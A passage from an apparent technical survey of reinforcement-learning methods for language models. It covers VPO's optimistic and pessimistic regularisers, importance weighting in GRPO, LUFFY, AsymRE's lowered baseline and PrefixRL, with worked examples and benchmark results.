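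DPO loss + s · αβ · average of log π(y) over answers y from the calibration policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The extra term lowers the probability of the calibration policy's answers in online training, which leaves more for other answers, and raises it in offline training.

### Answers with few comparisons

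Suppose the reference model gives a standard answer 80% of the time and an unusual one 20% of the time. Each answer has won half of their comparisons, the calibration policy always gives the standard answer, α is 2 and β is 1. The trained policy then gives the unusual answer with these probabilities:

| Comparisons | Optimistic | No regulariser | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 20% | 15% |
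| 400 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Like a confidence width, the regulariser matters only while the comparisons leave some uncertainty. In the offline guarantee, α grows as the square root of the number of comparisons, so the bias fades more slowly than in the table.

The result depends heavily on the calibration policy. If it matches the reference model, the regulariser measures how far the trained policy is from it, and neither sign has any effect in the table's example. If the unusual answer has won only one of four comparisons, its probability is 8% without a regulariser, 5% with the optimistic sign and 10% with the pessimistic one. The optimistic sign therefore makes the model less likely to retry an answer that may have lost by chance.

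VPO is optimistic about the value of the best policy, which doesn't always give each rarely seen answer a bonus. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves more generally that existing exploratory bonuses of this kind can fail to be optimistic. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses a more direct method, fitting the rewards first and then adding an explicit bonus for uncertainty.

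### Guarantees and tests of VPO

Both guarantees assume that rewards are linear in d known features. Over T online rounds, VPO's regret is at most of the order of

exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT)

up to logarithmic factors. C limits the size of the reward parameters, and κ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy's and the reference model's probability of an answer. The growth with T matches UCB's, but the constant can be enormous. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 160,000.

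Offline, VPO's suboptimality gap shrinks like 1/√N for N comparisons. VPO is pessimistic in the usual sense, because its policy does as well as possible under the worst reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. However, the bound depends on how well the data cover both the learned policy and the best one, so it is weaker than PEVI's guarantee, which only needs the data to cover the best policy.

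In bandit simulations, optimistic VPO had slightly higher regret than the greedy method for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later. Pessimistic VPO had a consistently smaller suboptimality gap. Mei and colleagues also tested pessimistic VPO on three language models using multiple-choice science questions, and it beat DPO on all three. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady.

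The online results are weaker. On a summarisation task, VPO beat an online version of DPO, by more with a larger α, though its progress was less steady. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general prompts, its best win rate over three rounds was 22.5%, against 22.2% for DPO. The DPO figures came from another paper, and such a small difference is little evidence that optimism helps.

None of these tests combined optimism and pessimism in one learner. Online VPO applies the same optimistic regulariser to the reward estimate from all comparisons, old and new. Whether VPO is optimistic or pessimistic therefore depends on whether the model is still collecting data, which fits the argument from purpose better than a rule based on each record's origin.

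### Correcting for who wrote the answer

Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to train models on mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, sometimes divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage.

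This update assumes that the current model wrote the answers. If another policy wrote them, an importance weight can correct for the mismatch:

weight = current model's probability of the answer / the other policy's probability of it

If the current model would give an answer 20% of the time and the other policy gave it 10% of the time, each copy of that answer in the data counts twice. Unlike a confidence width, this weight doesn't shrink as records accumulate. Training would still need it even if we knew every answer's value exactly, so it is neither pessimistic nor optimistic.

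The exact weight for an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000, so a few long answers can dominate an update. Practical methods therefore weight each token separately, often with limits on the weights, and accept some bias. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) splits the weight into two factors, one for the difference between the old policy and the latest one, and one for the change during the current update. This split keeps the usual limit on how far each update can move the policy, even when the answers come from several older policies.

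### Learning from another model's solutions

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a stronger model's solutions to GRPO. For each question, its method, LUFFY, groups seven answers from the model in training with one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. If the model's own answers are all wrong, DeepSeek-R1's solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer has −0.125. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero. The model in training therefore learns from DeepSeek-R1's solutions mainly on questions it can't yet solve.

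Ordinary importance weights would teach it little in such cases, because the teacher's most useful steps are often ones the model considers unlikely. LUFFY replaces each token's ratio x with

f(x) = x / (x + 0.1)

and sets the teacher's probability to 1, so x is simply the model's own probability of the token. The table shows how strongly each method raises the log-probability of a token from the teacher, before multiplying by the advantage.

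| Model's probability of the token | Plain imitation | Without the reshaping | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

LUFFY's rule is better described as selective imitation than as optimism. It gives more weight to tokens the model rarely writes, but a token's low probability doesn't measure uncertainty about its value, and the program has already confirmed that the teacher's solution is correct. The rule also doesn't exactly correct for the mismatch, since the teacher's real probabilities are seldom 1 and the reshaping changes the weights again.

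The table shows average scores after training the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math. The first column covers six mathematics tests and the second covers three tests in other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Imitation, then own answers | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise that LUFFY scored 6.4 points higher in mathematics than earlier published methods. The fairer comparison is with their own run that used the same questions but only the model's own answers. LUFFY beat that run by 4.6 points in mathematics and only 0.5 in other subjects. Without the reshaping, the model improved faster at first but ended up no better than when it trained on its own answers alone. The teacher helped most when the model had little to learn from its own attempts. On a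 set of hard questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters stopped earning rewards when it trained only on its own answers, but improved steadily with LUFFY.

LUFFY's lead over imitation followed by reinforcement learning is now doubtful. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that software bugs affected LUFFY's imitation baseline, and concludes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT, the imitation stage) followed by reinforcement learning does better than mixed methods. Another mixed method, HPT, imitates the teacher only when all the model's own attempts at a question fail. The paper points out that in HPT's ablations, plain imitation was at least as good as off-policy reinforcement learning for using the teacher's solutions.

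### Learning less from old failures

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, don't use importance weights at all. Their method, AsymRE, trains on answers from an older version of the model and follows the average of

(reward − V) × gradient of log π(answer)

When the model trains on its own fresh answers, the baseline V affects the noise in the updates but not their average. When the model trains on old answers, V also affects which policy it learns. A lower V gives more weight to successes and less to failures.

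When a model trains on fresh samples, it soon stops producing the failed ones, so they disappear from the data and no longer affect training. Failures in old data remain there, and updates can keep lowering their probability. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that the part of the objective that penalizes these failures has no lower limit and can eventually ruin the model.

Arnal and colleagues calculate the policy that training ends with for a single question with a fixed list of answers. Suppose the old policy gives a decent answer (reward 0.6) 70% of the time, an excellent one (reward 0.9) 10% of the time, and a useless one (reward 0) 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.51.

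| Baseline V | Decent | Excellent | Useless | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.41 | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0.62 |
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0.65 |

If the baseline V equals the old average, the policy permanently loses the excellent answer. With V = 0.41, the policy keeps it, and a second round of training on data from the new policy raises that answer's share to 18%. However, a very low baseline slows progress because the method then mostly copies the old policy.

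In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 trained on school mathematics problems, using answers from a version of itself that was up to 250 updates old. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. All seven runs with V equal to the group average eventually collapsed. Seven runs with V set 0.1 below that average were more stable, and Arnal and colleagues suggest lowering V by about this much.

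If one of eight answers is correct, the shift changes its advantage from 1.75 to 1.85 and that of each wrong answer from −0.25 to −0.15. If all eight are wrong, each now has an advantage of +0.1, so the update makes all of them slightly more likely. This happens because, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains, lowering the baseline is the same as adding a term that trains the model to imitate every old answer, right or wrong.

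### Pessimism in the baseline

That imitation term resembles the one in TD3+BC and keeps the policy close to the data, so AsymRE is pessimistic by the definitions used here. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, connect AsymRE to the usual theory of pessimism. They study a version that also penalises distance from a reference model. Lowering the baseline means their guarantee requires only single-policy coverage instead of all-policy coverage. They show that the lowered baseline amounts to planning for an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data.

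Importance weights correct the average update when another policy wrote the answers, but they don't provide this protection, because they can't show whether an answer missing from the data is good. Cao and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate tools.

In their analysis, the shift also shrinks as data accumulate. With eight answers per question, it is about 0.04 for 100 questions and 0.004 for 10,000. AsymRE's shift stays at 0.1, so it has the same weakness as a fixed α in CQL. The guarantee doesn't cover the version that Arnal and colleagues tested, which has no penalty for distance from a reference model.

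*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO on old data and found mixed results. AsymRE averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4. AsymRE scored higher on four, including MATH500 (79.2 to 70.2), but lower on AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (14.2 to 18.5 on the last). One possible reason is that lowering the baseline works by partly ignoring failures, which *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues limits how much the model can learn from old data.

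### Reusing old answers in 2026

Other recent methods change which old answers the model trains on. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replays valuable old answers but lowers their priority as they age, because language models change quickly during training. *Buffer Matters* (2026) combines fresh answers, old answers to difficult questions, and high-quality old answers, and selects each group by a separate rule. Both methods treat samples differently by age or origin, but neither measures how uncertain an answer's value is. *Apriel-Reasoner* avoids most of the problem of stale data by updating the model's weights while it is still writing answers, which keeps the training data close to the current policy.

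PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses old solutions without training on them. It gives the model the beginning of a correct old solution, and the model writes the rest. The update trains only on the newly written part, so the method needs neither an importance weight nor a penalty for old data. Some questions come without a partial solution, because the model must eventually solve them from the start.

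The earlier corridor shows why this can help. If the agent has one recorded run to the end, it can practise from the last room first, then from the one before it, and so on, so it never has to make 20 correct choices by luck. Setlur and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of attempts ordinary training needs grows exponentially with the length of the answer, while the number PrefixRL needs does not. They also prove that practising from these starting points doesn't change which policies are best if the old solutions are correct and the model can represent them.

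On problems that the original model almost never solved in 512 attempts, PrefixRL needed half as much computation as imitation followed by reinforcement learning to reach the same training reward, even counting the computation used to find the old solutions. On three held-out sets of competition problems, it scored over 10 points higher than the other methods, including LUFFY and training with importance weights. Solutions from a different model family worked about as well as the model's own. The method still needs at least one correct solution to each hard problem, and finding one can take very many attempts.
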